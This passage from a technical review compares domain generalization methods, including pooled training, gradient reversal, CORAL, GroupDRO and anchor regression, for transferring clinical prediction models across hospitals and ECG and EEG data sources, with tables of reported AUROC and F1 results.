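- sepsis, also predicted every hour for the next six hours.

Death rates ranged from 5.5% in eICU to 15.8% in Amsterdam, partly because the researchers left out everyone who died or was discharged within 30 hours. This roughly halved the Amsterdam group, since the median stay there was 24 hours. Ozyurt and colleagues found a death rate of 8.6% among the 19,840 Amsterdam stays they kept. Kidney injury ranged from 18.6% of stays in Amsterdam to 41.7% in MIMIC-IV, and sepsis from 4.2% to 6.6%.

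The sepsis label also differs between databases. In Amsterdam and MIMIC-IV, a suspected infection required both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. HiRID and eICU had no reliable culture data, so antibiotics alone were enough there. Making patient representations hospital-invariant cannot correct this difference. The researchers also dropped 80 of the 208 eICU hospitals because those hospitals had no recorded sepsis cases.

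The table gives AUROCs for a recurrent network. The columns after the oracle show the best and worst results from training on a single other database, and finally the results from training on the other three pooled.

| Outcome and held-out database | Oracle | Best single database | Worst single database | Other three, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Amsterdam | 0.839 | 0.825 | 0.753 | 0.827 |
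| Death, HiRID | 0.859 | 0.808 | 0.746 | 0.785 |
| Death, eICU | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.730 | 0.828 |
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 0.869 | 0.848 | 0.756 | 0.839 |
| Kidney injury, Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.704 | 0.856 |
| Kidney injury, HiRID | 0.826 | 0.709 | 0.645 | 0.683 |
| Kidney injury, eICU | 0.875 | 0.842 | 0.640 | 0.804 |
| Kidney injury, MIMIC-IV | 0.876 | 0.848 | 0.641 | 0.835 |
| Sepsis, Amsterdam | 0.753 | 0.723 | 0.697 | 0.742 |
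| Sepsis, HiRID | 0.785 | 0.722 | 0.672 | 0.746 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.741 | 0.697 | 0.597 | 0.711 |
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.764 | 0.657 | 0.787 |

The largest drop Rockenschaub and colleagues report is 0.210, for a kidney injury model that scored 0.885 in Amsterdam and 0.675 in eICU. Measured against the oracle, the model trained on HiRID did slightly worse, scoring 0.235 lower in each American database. An American database was the best single source in eleven of the twelve tests.

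Pooled training removed most of the risk of choosing a bad source database. It beat the best single database in all four sepsis tests and two of the four death tests, but in none of the kidney injury tests. Even matching the best single database is useful, because a vendor would not know in advance which one it was. On average, pooled training scored 0.045 below the oracle. It also often overestimated risks, so a new hospital would still have to recalibrate the model.

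### Pooled training against five other methods

The remaining loss of 0.045 is what an invariance method could hope to recover. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five methods that aim to improve transfer, and gradient reversal was not one of them:

- CORAL penalizes differences between databases in the means and covariances of the representations.
- VREx penalizes differences between databases in the outcome loss.
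- Fishr penalizes differences in how much the outcome predictor's gradients vary from patient to patient.
- MLDG rehearses the transfer by treating some training databases as temporary test sets at each step.
- GroupDRO gives the most weight to whichever database currently has the highest loss.

The next table averages the AUROCs over the four held-out databases.

| Method | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
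|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.747 |
| CORAL | 0.816 | 0.777 | 0.744 |
| VREx | 0.814 | 0.740 | 0.691 |
| Fishr | 0.744 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| MLDG | 0.821 | 0.773 | 0.737 |
| GroupDRO | 0.825 | 0.798 | 0.740 |

No method beat pooled training consistently. GroupDRO came closest. It was significantly better in two of the twelve tests and never significantly worse, but its average gain across all twelve was only about 0.001. Fishr did worst, with an AUROC of 0.562 for sepsis in Amsterdam, compared with 0.742 for pooled training.

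Of the five methods, CORAL is the most similar to gradient reversal because it also aligns representations. It changed the AUROC by at most 0.006 for death and sepsis. For kidney injury, it raised the AUROC from 0.683 to 0.713 in HiRID but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.723 in eICU. These results are only indirect evidence about gradient reversal, because its domain classifier can also detect differences between distributions that have the same means and covariances. Gradient reversal can therefore align hospitals more closely than CORAL, but it can also remove more information about illness.

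Pooled training fell furthest below the oracle on kidney injury in HiRID, by 0.143. VREx, Fishr and CORAL also had their largest gains there, of 0.071, 0.047 and 0.030. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports the clearest gains at the most dissimilar targets, using a method without a domain classifier. But a large loss did not guarantee a gain, since pooled training lost 0.071 on kidney injury in eICU and the same three methods lowered performance there by 0.081 to 0.168.

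The hyperparameter search may have put some methods at a disadvantage. Rockenschaub and colleagues drew the penalty weights for CORAL, VREx and Fishr at random between 100 and 10,000. Suppose the outcome losses at three databases are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their variance is 0.0067, so even a weight of 100 gives a VREx penalty of 0.67, more than twice the average loss of 0.3. Reducing the total loss would then depend largely on equalizing the losses across databases, and the easiest way to do that may be to predict worse where the model was doing well. The search did not include weights near zero, which would have reproduced pooled training. The poor results for VREx and Fishr therefore show that strong penalties hurt performance, but not whether a mild penalty would have been harmless.

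### Adversarial training on an unseen region

*Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* includes one of the few tests of gradient reversal on hospitals left out of training. The training data came from eICU patients in the Northeast, West and South of the United States, and the test data came from patients in the Midwest. The input was a sequence of diagnosis and treatment codes from earlier visits, so the test covers the order of events but not hourly measurements. The two tasks were predicting readmission and predicting the diagnoses at the next visit.

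UdonCare groups patients by disease, using the tree-shaped standard classification of diagnoses, and does not try to hide the region. For each patient, it estimates a vector r that describes the patient's groups, then subtracts the part of the patient's representation p that points in the direction of r. If p is (3, 1) and r is (1, 1), that part is (2, 2), and the outcome predictor receives (1, −1).

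The table gives the AUROC for readmission and, for diagnoses, the recall among each patient's ten highest-ranked predictions. The conditional adversary aligns representations across domains among patients with the same outcome. Invariant risk minimization aims to learn a representation for which the same outcome predictor works best in every domain. *ManyDG* (2023) treats every patient as a separate domain.

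| Method | Readmission, AUROC | Diagnoses, recall |
|---|---|---|
| No method | 0.513 | 0.714 |
| DANN | 0.543 | 0.757 |
| Conditional adversary | 0.540 | 0.739 |
| MLDG | 0.543 | 0.753 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.583 | 0.765 |
| *ManyDG* | 0.602 | 0.769 |
| UdonCare | 0.621 | 0.770 |
| Oracle | 0.693 | 0.791 |

For readmission, DANN recovered about 17% of the gap between no method and the oracle, compared with 39% for invariant risk minimization and 60% for UdonCare. For diagnoses, DANN recovered 56% of the gap. Aligning within each outcome did not improve on plain DANN on either task, although label shift theory suggests that it should be the safer choice.

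These gains are hard to interpret because the starting point was so low. An AUROC of 0.513 for readmission is close to guessing, so the network trained on three regions had learned almost nothing that applied in the fourth. The UdonCare paper also reports its own runs of all the competing methods. The best two methods for readmission did not use the regions as domains at all, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that hiding where a patient was treated is the best way to make a model transfer.

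### An adversary combined with a second penalty

The most favourable result for adversarial training on an unseen hospital comes from *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (Zhang and Li, 2026). Zhang and Li trained a model on records from three hospital systems and tested it on a fourth, predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and acute deterioration within 48 hours. The model has a domain classifier with gradient reversal and an invariant-risk penalty on differences between the weights of the best linear outcome predictors for each hospital.

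The oxygen setting in Boston and Dresden shows how the two parts differ. If the best weight on that feature is 0.5 in one city and −0.5 in the other, the difference is 1 and the penalty for that feature is 1² = 1, which pushes the encoder to drop it. The domain classifier depends only on how the feature is distributed. If oxygen settings had the same distribution in both cities, it would not push the encoder to drop the feature, even though the best weights have opposite signs. If one hospital has sicker patients but severity predicts death in the same way at both, the domain classifier pushes the encoder to remove information about severity, and the penalty does not.

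All the models had the same encoder, with about 40 million weights. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted risks and observed rates, so lower is better.

| Model | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, held-out hospital | Calibration error, held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training by filling in hidden entries, then fine-tuning | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.061 |
| Contrastive pre-training | 0.858 | 0.806 | 0.066 |
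| Ordinary supervised training | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.055 |
| Adversary and invariant-risk penalty | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.039 |

The full model's AUROC was 0.023 higher than that of ordinary training at the held-out hospital and no lower at the training hospitals. Zhang and Li also tested each part alone, and the AUROC at the held-out hospital was 0.834 with only the adversary and 0.831 with only the invariant-risk penalty. The adversary therefore added 0.015 to ordinary training and 0.011 to a model that already had the penalty.

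That is a larger gain than the domain classifier usually gave between Boston and Amsterdam, but the evidence is thin. The paper does not name the hospitals or give the number of patients, and it reports no variation between training runs. Bouaziz and Chebouba's chest X-ray models varied by much more than 0.015 between runs with an adversary, so this gain could easily be chance. The paper tests on only one held-out hospital and does not state how the researchers chose the weights on the two penalties. It also has no oracle for comparison, so part of the drop from 0.865 to 0.819 may come from patients who are harder to rank.

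The paper's theory is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and Li assume that a hospital's working practices affect the record but not the outcome, which rules out differences in the quality of treatment. Their domain classifier does not receive the outcome, so it pushes towards aligning hospitals across all patients, rather than among patients with the same outcome as they describe. Overall alignment conflicts with accurate prediction when death rates differ between hospitals.

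A linear classifier was trained on the finished representations to check for remaining hospital information. It classified 72.1% of patients by hospital correctly after ordinary training and 39.7% with the full model. Guessing would be right 33% of the time with three hospitals of equal size, and more often if one were much larger, so the full model seems to have hidden most of the hospital information that a linear classifier can find. The paper does not report how easily a classifier could tell the held-out hospital's patients from the others, which matters most for transfer.

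### When the held-out group hardly differs

A leave-one-out test is informative only if pooled training loses accuracy at the held-out site. In their 2021 eICU benchmark, Zhang and colleagues held out the South because its patients' demographics looked the most distinct, but a network trained on pooled data from the other three regions did better there than one trained on the South's own data. Those three regions had 18,007 patients and the South had 10,827, so the extra data probably outweighed any regional difference.

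The seven special methods scored between 0.856 and 0.876, all slightly below pooled training. Those with an adjustable invariance term scored highest when the term was so weak that training was effectively pooled. The researchers conclude that the unmodified eICU data cannot fairly test methods of this kind.

Grouping hospitals by region may have hidden the differences between them, because each region combines many hospitals and their peculiarities tend to average out. However, according to Rockenschaub and colleagues, Spathis and Hyland also struggled in a later study to find groups of eICU patients to which models failed to transfer.

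English hospitals may also be too similar for this kind of test. When Yang and colleagues used an adversary to hide the hospital, they tested the model on other patients from the same four NHS trusts, so no hospital was left out. In a separate experiment, they trained a COVID-19 model on Oxford patients alone, with an adversary that hid ethnicity, and tested it at the other three trusts. Hiding ethnicity left the AUROC unchanged in Bedfordshire and lowered it by 0.003 to 0.010 in Portsmouth and Birmingham. With or without the adversary, the AUROC was at least 0.857 at every new trust, compared with about 0.867 for later patients in Oxford, so changing hospital caused almost no loss for any method to correct.

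### The strength of the baseline

An invariance method looks better when the network it starts from is weak. UdonCare also tested DANN within MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, on held-out patients who had a different type of insurance or came from later years. It describes DANN's improvement as minimal, but the AUROC for death rose from 0.550 to 0.633 in MIMIC-III and from 0.591 to 0.638 in MIMIC-IV. For readmission, where the unadapted networks already scored above 0.60, the gains were 0.017 and 0.007. The pooled networks of Rockenschaub and colleagues scored 0.79 to 0.83 for death at databases left out of training. These scores are not directly comparable because the tasks and inputs differ, but a gain of several points is much easier to achieve from 0.55 than from 0.83.

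Pooled training also depends on how the databases are weighted. Rockenschaub and colleagues weight each database equally, so for predicting death, Amsterdam's 10,535 stays count as much as eICU's 113,382. This may explain why pooling did worse than training on the best single database for kidney injury. Models trained on the European databases transferred badly on that task, and equal weighting gave those databases more influence than weighting by size would have. Weighting every patient equally could have produced a stronger baseline, or a weaker one for European targets.

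The leave-one-out studies described here also do not compare invariance methods with a pooled logistic regression, so some of the gains from these methods may only correct a weakness that a simpler model would not have had. When Bohlen and colleagues compared Boston and Dresden, the simpler models transferred best. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* describes a similar pattern in forecasting patients' time series at hospitals left out of training. The error of a recurrent network rose by 12.8% at the new hospital, and that of ARIMA, a classical statistical method, by 7.9%, though the recurrent network was still more accurate overall. The paper suggests domain-adversarial training as a way to close the gap but does not test it.

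### The number of training hospitals

With few training hospitals, a local link between a measuring habit and risk can look like a general rule. Suppose the habit is equally likely to be linked to higher or lower risk at each hospital, independently of the others. The link would point the same way at all three of a set of three hospitals a quarter of the time, but at all ten of a set of ten only once in 512. An invariance method trained on three hospitals would therefore often treat the link as stable and keep it, while one trained on ten could nearly always detect the conflict. But pooled training also benefits from more hospitals, because opposite local links tend to cancel out.

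Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that three training databases may have been too few for the special methods to find stable relationships, while in eICU, with its 208 hospitals, pooled training already transfers so well that little is left to gain. They ask whether the special methods would work best with an intermediate number of hospitals. Their experiment could not answer this, partly because it treated all of eICU as one domain, so the methods were not trained to remove differences among its hospitals.

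Results also depend on how much the training hospitals differ. In one simulated shift, Zhang and colleagues altered each patient's recorded admission weight so that it was linked to death in the three training regions and linked the opposite way in the South. When the link was similarly strong in the three training regions, pooled training scored 0.388 in the South and the best special method scored 0.440. When the link's strength varied more between those regions but had the same average, the scores rose to 0.556 and 0.655. The added variety therefore improved the pooled training score more than switching to any special method did. When the average link was twice as strong, however, every method scored below 0.3 at either level of variation.

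More hospitals also make it easier to choose λ. Researchers in these studies mostly chose settings by accuracy on held-out patients from the training hospitals, which favours weak alignment. Leaving out each training hospital in turn, and choosing the λ that works best on average at the one left out, would better imitate real use. Johnson and colleagues found that cross-validation across many hospitals gives a reasonable estimate of accuracy at new ones. With three training hospitals, each λ would get only three such tests, each using a model trained on two hospitals.

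In the journal version of their study, *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning* (2024), Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues conclude that even with several hospitals in the training data, good performance at a new hospital still depended on some of them being similar to it. All four of their databases came from the United States and western Europe, so their results give little guidance for a hospital like the one in Ho Chi Minh City.

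## Tests on heart and brain recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's. Both produce dense waveforms. A standard ECG lasts ten seconds and has 12 leads, each a different view of the heart, so a machine sampling 500 times a second collects 60,000 values with no gaps. By contrast, the hourly grid that Ozyurt and colleagues used for the Boston and Amsterdam data had at most 1,968 cells per patient, many with no new measurement.

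### Why waveforms might suit alignment

In ward records, a model can identify the hospital largely from what staff measure and how often, which also depend on how ill the patient is. In heart and brain recordings, it can do so mainly from the equipment and its setup, such as the sampling rate, amplifier gain, filters and electrode positions. A machine's sampling rate doesn't depend on how ill the patient is, so an encoder can discard its effects and lose little information about illness. Gradient reversal should therefore be more likely to work on these recordings than on ward records.

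Removing equipment differences can still do harm. Tall waves in some ECG leads are a sign of thickened heart muscle. If one hospital's machines record at a lower gain, an encoder could remove the difference by discarding wave height, and the model would then miss the thickening. Rescaling the signal would be better, but either solution would prevent the domain classifier from telling the hospitals apart.

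Differences in labelling are a bigger obstacle. *Analysis of an adaptive lead weighted ResNet for multiclass classification* (2021) gives the example of left axis deviation, a tilt in the direction of the heart's electrical signal. British textbooks require an inverted main wave in lead II for this diagnosis, while some Chinese ones do not. Two hospitals could therefore label identical recordings differently, and no representation of the signal alone would let a model match both labels.

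### The PhysioNet challenges

In 2020 and 2021, entrants to the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, a yearly public contest, had to detect heart abnormalities in ECGs. The organisers scored entries on hidden recordings, some from institutions that had supplied no training data. The score gives partial credit for confusing conditions that call for similar treatment. A perfect program scores 1, and one that labels every recording normal scores 0. *3KG* (2021) describes the 2020 training data as 43,134 recordings from four sources with 111 diagnoses, 27 of which counted towards the score.

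*Classification of 12-lead ECG Signals With Adversarial Multi-Source Domain Generalization* (Hasani, Bitarafan and Soleymani Baghshah, 2020) describes a competition entry that uses gradient reversal. The network's encoder has two convolutional branches, one for fine detail and one for coarse patterns, each followed by an LSTM. A domain classifier with four outputs is trained to predict which dataset a recording came from. The outcome loss skips any diagnosis that the recording's dataset does not label.

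The entry scored 0.629 in cross-validation on the training data and 0.437 on the hidden test, which placed it fifth of 41 teams. The drop of 0.19 shows that the network did not transfer well even with gradient reversal. Hasani and colleagues did not submit a version without reversal, so it is unclear whether reversal helped. Other teams also scored lower on the hidden data, including the second-placed team, which did not use an adversary.

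Hasani and colleagues compared models with and without the adversary on the public data, training on three datasets and testing on the fourth. The average score was 0.352 with the adversary and 0.343 without it. They do not report results for each dataset or the variation between runs. The test was also easier than it looks, because two of the four datasets, CPSC and CPSC-Extra, come from the same source. *Towards Domain Generalization for ECG and EEG Classification* (Ballas and Diou, 2023) treats them as a single domain for that reason.

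*Deep Discriminative Domain Generalization with Adversarial Feature Learning for Classifying ECG Signals* (Shang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar design used in the 2021 contest, which also tested programs on fewer leads. The team trained a convolutional network with and without gradient reversal and held out recordings from Ningbo, China.

| Leads | Training sources, no adversary | Training sources, adversary | Ningbo, no adversary | Ningbo, adversary |
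|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The adversary raised the score in Ningbo by 0.028 on average and lowered it at the training sources by 0.034. With all 12 leads, it closed only 0.01 of a 0.32 gap. Shang and colleagues suggest that differences in diagnostic criteria may explain part of the remaining gap. They set λ to 0.05 "empirically" but do not say which recordings they used to choose it. If they used Ningbo's, the reported gains there are somewhat too high.

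The researchers had expected the adversarial network to perform worse on recordings from the training sources. Most of the hidden recordings from those sources had a sampling rate of 500 Hz, so they planned to send all 500 Hz recordings to the ordinary network and the rest to the adversarial one. A technical error kept the adversarial network out of the final test, so it has no hidden-test score.

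In both entries, the domain classifier also receives the patient's age and sex, which the encoder cannot change. The encoder therefore only has to remove differences between hospitals among patients of the same age and sex. This is less strict than full alignment, because the representations from a hospital with older patients can still reflect the additional illness that comes with age. Neither team tested whether including age and sex made a difference.

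Another 2021 entry, *A Mixed-Domain Self-Attention Network for Multilabel Cardiac Irregularity Classification Using Reduced-Lead Electrocardiogram* (2022), calls an earlier domain-adversarial result unsatisfactory on unseen data and uses a different technique.

### Five sources, one network

Bektanov (2025) made a fuller comparison in a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Enhancing Cross-Hospital Generalizability of Deep Learning Models in ECG Classification*. Bektanov trained the same network with and without gradient reversal on four ECG sources and tested it on a fifth, using each of the five sources once as the test set. The scores are AUROCs averaged over 17 diagnoses. The adversarial network used λ = 0.05, the value from Shang and colleagues. For two of the sources, Bektanov also tried six values of λ between 0.01 and 1 and chose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out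 recordings from the training sources.

| Source left out | No adversary | Adversary, λ = 0.05 | Adversary, λ chosen on training sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC and CPSC-Extra, China | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Shandong Provincial Hospital, China | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| G12EC, United States | 0.92 | 0.92 | not tried |
| PTB and PTB-XL, Germany | 0.93 | 0.93 | not tried |
| Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo, China | 0.94 | 0.94 | not tried |

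The adversary raised scores by 0.01 to 0.02 at two sources and made no difference at the other three. Variation between training runs could explain about half of the larger gain, which was on CPSC. The network scored 0.90 there with no adversary and 0.91 with a λ of 0.001, which is almost the same as having none.

In the thesis, λ also had little effect over a wide range. On CPSC, values from 0.001 to 10 gave AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.92, whatever share of the training data Bektanov used. Performance generally fell at values of 50 and above, and at 1,000 the network trained on all the data scored 0.60.

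These AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96 look much better than Shang and colleagues' challenge scores of 0.43 to 0.49 on Ningbo, but the studies differ in their diagnoses, training data and measures. Unlike AUROC, the challenge score depends on a yes-or-no decision for each diagnosis. Thresholds that suit the training hospitals may be wrong for a hospital with different patients or diagnostic criteria. Much of the drop in the challenges may therefore come from unsuitable thresholds, which a few local labels could correct without alignment.

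### Photographs of printed ECGs

Gradient reversal made a much larger difference in Gliner, Makarov and colleagues (2023), *Using domain adaptation for classification of healthy and disease conditions*. Many clinics have ECGs only on paper, and a phone is the easiest way to digitise them. Gliner and colleagues had 79,226 labelled scans from an emergency department in New York. They printed 40 of these scans and filmed the pages under flickering light and shadow, which gave 39,613 video frames to use as unlabelled target data. They trained a separate network for each of 14 heart conditions.

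On frames from 121 other recordings, the network trained only on scans had an average AUROC of 0.62. Gradient reversal raised it to 0.83, adding randomly distorted copies of the scans raised it to 0.86, and adjusting two other settings raised it to 0.91. The last gain is the least certain, because Gliner and colleagues compared these versions on the filmed test recordings. They also report AUROCs of 0.94 to 1 on ECG layouts absent from the network's training data, but those frames came from only 13 printed recordings.

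They found that a constant λ worked poorly. The signs of a heart condition are much fainter than the difference between a scan and a phone picture, and the balance between the two changes during training. A constant weight strong enough for the end of training may disrupt the encoder before it has learned to recognise the condition. Their formula for λ is 0.85e^(5.5p), where p is the fraction of training completed. λ starts at 0.85, reaches 13 halfway through and would end at 208, whereas Ganin and colleagues' schedule never exceeds 1. Either the formula contains a misprint, or the networks trained with it tolerated far stronger reversal than Bektanov's did. Training ended early, once accuracy stopped improving, so λ may never have come near 208.

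This task is close to ideal for alignment because the printed ECGs and the scans came from the same emergency department, with the same labelling habits, and only the image changed. At a new hospital, the patients and the doctors' judgement also differ, which may be why the gains between ECG sources were so much smaller.

### Sleep stages from EEG

Sleep specialists divide a night's recording into 30-second segments and assign each to one of five stages: wakefulness, three depths of non-REM sleep, and REM sleep, when most dreams occur. Scoring by hand is slow, so a network trained on hospital recordings and used on home devices would save a lot of time. But home devices often have electrodes in unusual places, and the patients and scorers may differ too.

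Heremans, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *From unsupervised to semi-supervised adversarial domain adaptation in EEG-based sleep staging*, used 200 hospital recordings from Montreal as the source and three sets of recordings from non-standard or wearable electrodes as targets. They compared three versions of adversarial training:

- The basic version uses no target labels and has one stage predictor for both domains.
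- The pseudo-label version gives the target its own predictor and trains it to agree with the source predictor's output on target recordings.
- The semi-supervised version trains the target's predictor on true labels from two target recordings.

They train the encoder to make the domain classifier give the wrong answer by swapping the domain labels in the encoder's loss, instead of using a reversal layer. The aim is the same, but when the classifier is almost certain of the correct domain, a reversed gradient nearly disappears, while the gradient from swapped labels is at its strongest.

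The basic version raised accuracy by 7% to 27% relative to no adaptation, where a rise from 60% to 66% would count as 10%. Pseudo-labels, true labels and a better-matched source raised accuracy further. Heremans and colleagues argue that some target labels are necessary in principle when scorers differ, because the link between signal and stage then changes as well. Sleep-stage labels are quick to collect. A technician can score two eight-hour nights, about 1,900 segments, in roughly four hours, whereas 1,900 labels for death in intensive care require 1,900 patients.

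Like DANN, the basic version matches whole domains, so it could align one dataset's deep sleep with another's light sleep. *Transferring structured knowledge in unsupervised domain adaptation* addresses this with two extra adversaries, one for the sleep stage and one for the individual sleeper.

Adapting a network to one person has worked less well. Heremans and colleagues gained 1% to 2% over a non-personalized network, while *Personalization of automatic sleep scoring* (Lorenzen, Heremans and colleagues, 2024) found no benefit from adversarial adaptation on wearable EEG.

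Ahangarkiasari, Damgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised domain transfer*, apply the adversary to the predictions instead of the representation. Their domain classifier receives the predicted sleep stages for a whole night and is trained to distinguish clean from damaged recordings. Sleep stages follow typical patterns over a night, so the encoder learns to produce plausible sequences from damaged signals. They added simulated faults to 3,931 recordings from 18 datasets and measured agreement with a standard network's output on the clean signals. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from 0.30 to 0.41 with frequent electrical spikes and from 0.27 to 0.42 with heavy filtering. Networks trained with labels for the damaged signals did better.

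Two further checks weaken these results. Adaptation raised kappa from 0.23 to 0.42 when an EEG channel was replaced by noise, but had no effect when Ahangarkiasari and colleagues repeated their standard signal cleaning after adding the noise. They also found no significant benefit in a real transfer to a second sleep study. They think its 120 recordings were too few, since their method needed several thousand to work well. Label shift is another possible cause. The damaged and clean recordings came from the same datasets, so they had similar proportions of each sleep stage. A study of people who sleep differently would have different proportions, and the adversary would push the predictions towards the wrong ones.

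### Eleven methods with one encoder

Most of these studies compare a new method with the researchers' own versions of older ones, often with different encoders and different amounts of tuning. *ADATIME* (Ragab, Eldele and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark designed to remove those differences. It runs 11 adaptation methods on five datasets: three of human movement, one of machinery vibrations, and one of sleep EEG from 20 healthy people. Except in the machinery data, each person is a domain, so the benchmark tests transfer between people, not hospitals. Methods are scored from 0 to 100 by F1 averaged over classes, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

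When every method used the same encoder, techniques designed for images did as well as or better than those designed for time series. The ranking of the methods changed little across three kinds of convolutional encoder. The choice of encoder could matter far more than the choice of method. On one movement dataset, ten methods scored between 49 and 66 with an LSTM encoder and between 80 and 94 with a convolutional one. This supports the suspicion that much of CoDATS's lead over the recurrent models, VRADA and R-DANN, came from its encoder.

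Ragab and colleagues also compared four rules for choosing each method's settings. For every method and dataset they drew 100 random combinations of settings and trained each three times. The rules then picked the combination with the lowest loss on one of the following:

- labelled source examples;
- labelled source examples, with more weight on those that resemble the target's (deep embedded validation, or DEV);
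- five labelled target examples per class;
- all the labelled target test examples, which gives an upper limit because the same examples supply the final score.

The table shows F1 scores on sleep EEG for six of the methods. A network without adaptation scored 51.7, and one trained on the target person's labels scored 72.1.

| Method | Source labels | DEV | Five target labels per class | All target labels |
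|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 60.8 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| CDAN | 57.6 | 58.0 | 54.0 | 59.5 |
| CoDATS | 56.0 | 54.6 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| DIRT-T (domain classifier with extra penalties and a teacher network) | 60.8 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 |
| DDC (maximum mean discrepancy) | 60.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| MMDA (discrepancy, CORAL and confident predictions) | 60.6 | 58.6 | 61.1 | 63.5 |

DANN closed almost half of the gap between no adaptation and training on the target's labels, a larger share than adversarial methods usually closed between hospitals. But DDC, which has no domain classifier, did equally well. CoDATS, which has nearly the same design as DANN, scored 3 to 6 points lower, so implementation details can matter as much as the differences between methods.

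MMDA ranked first of the 11 methods with target labels but tied for sixth with source labels. DIRT-T fell from second to last under DEV. DANN's rank varied between second and seventh because the other methods' scores changed, while its own score stayed the same.

### Choosing λ without target labels

The best scores came from tuning on target labels, which a hospital without outcome labels can't do. Averaged over all the methods and datasets in the benchmark, the F1 score was 73.1 when tuning used all target labels, 70.4 with five target labels per class, 69.7 with source labels and 69.1 with DEV. Tuning on all target labels therefore overstated the performance such a hospital could expect by 3 to 4 points. Ragab and colleagues found that at least five of the 11 methods, including CoDATS, were originally tuned on target labels.

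Part of the overstatement is luck. If a method has 100 equally good settings with a true score of 70, and chance moves each measured score by about 2 points, the best measured score will typically be about 75. A method whose results vary more between settings gains more from this selection, so it can score higher than a steadier method without being better. Its lead disappears when researchers choose settings without using the target scores.

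Some settings do suit the target better, but source data often don't show which ones. In Bektanov's experiment, accuracy on held-out recordings from the training sources was between 0.95 and 0.97 for every λ from 0.01 to 1. With four different amounts of training data, the rule picked 0.01, 1, 0.05 and 1, which looks like chance. With all the data, it did not pick 0.05, the value that did best on CPSC. Using a λ from an earlier study worked at least as well as choosing one this way.

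DEV weights the loss on labelled source examples using a classifier trained to tell source representations from target ones. With equal numbers from each domain, an example that the classifier rates 80% likely to be from the source gets a weight of 0.25, and one rated 20% likely gets a weight of 4. As with importance weighting in general, large weights can make the estimate unstable, as Ragab and colleagues saw with small datasets. When alignment is perfect, every weight is 1 and DEV reduces to the ordinary source loss, so it cannot detect an encoder that has matched one hospital's dying patients with another's survivors.

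Other label-free rules can also miss wrongly matched classes. Gliner and colleagues saved a network only when it was at its best on scanned ECGs and the domain classifier was right 40% to 60% of the time, but an encoder that matched the wrong classes across domains could pass both tests. Wilson and colleagues mention a rule that prefers models whose target representations form tight clusters, but those clusters can still have the wrong labels.

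A few target labels would expose such a mismatch. On the movement datasets with balanced classes, five labels per class were nearly as good as the full set, and on one of these datasets 10 or 15 per class did no better. Five per class were much less reliable on WISDM, a movement dataset with unbalanced classes, where DANN scored 62.4 with all target labels but 46.4 with five per class, below the 48.6 of a network without adaptation. The classes are at least as unbalanced when predicting death in intensive care. At a hospital with a death rate of 5.5%, finding five deaths takes about 90 patients, and five deaths are too few to distinguish between values of λ unless one of them fails badly.

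## What other methods achieve with the same hospital data

A hospital that labels a few hundred patients to choose λ could use those labels in other ways, several of them simpler than adversarial training. The options depend on what the hospital can supply.

| The target hospital supplies | Options |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Pooled training, anchor regression, a large pre-trained model used unchanged |
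| Records without outcome labels | Gradient reversal, further pre-training on local records |
| Up to a few thousand labelled patients | Recalibration, refitting an outside model |
| Tens of thousands of labelled patients | Training a local model |

### Evening out average errors

Anchor regression needs no data from the target hospital. Londschien and colleagues applied it to 400,000 patients in nine intensive care databases and extended it to boosted trees, the type of model XGBoost builds. They predicted creatinine a day ahead, lactate four hours ahead, kidney injury within 48 hours, and circulatory failure (low blood pressure with high lactate) within eight hours.

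Ordinary regression minimizes the sum of squared errors. Anchor regression minimizes

(sum of squared errors) + (γ − 1) × (sum over databases of n·m²)

where n is the number of observations in a database and m is the model's average error there. At γ = 1 the penalty disappears. Suppose two databases have 100 observations each. Model A's squared errors add up to 38, but its predictions are 0.1 too high on average in one database and 0.1 too low in the other. Model B's squared errors add up to 40, and its average error is zero in both. Ordinary regression would choose A. At γ = 5 the penalty adds 8 to A's total, making it 46, so anchor regression would choose B.

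Anchor regression's penalty depends only on the average error at each hospital, so it does not force the model to hide which hospital a patient came from. If one hospital has sicker patients and the model correctly predicts more deaths there, the average error is zero at both hospitals and so is the penalty. Anchor regression therefore avoids the conflict with unequal death rates that Zhao and colleagues proved for alignment. However, it does not penalize a link that points in opposite directions at two hospitals, like the one between oxygen settings and death in Boston and Dresden, if the errors the link causes cancel out within each hospital.

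Londschien and colleagues tested a model on each of six core databases after training it on the other five. They then trained on all six and tested on three unusual groups: 12 hospitals around Chicago, infected patients in the Chinese city of Zigong, and a Chinese children's hospital. In *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024) report that the average age was under one year at the children's hospital and over 60 in the other databases.

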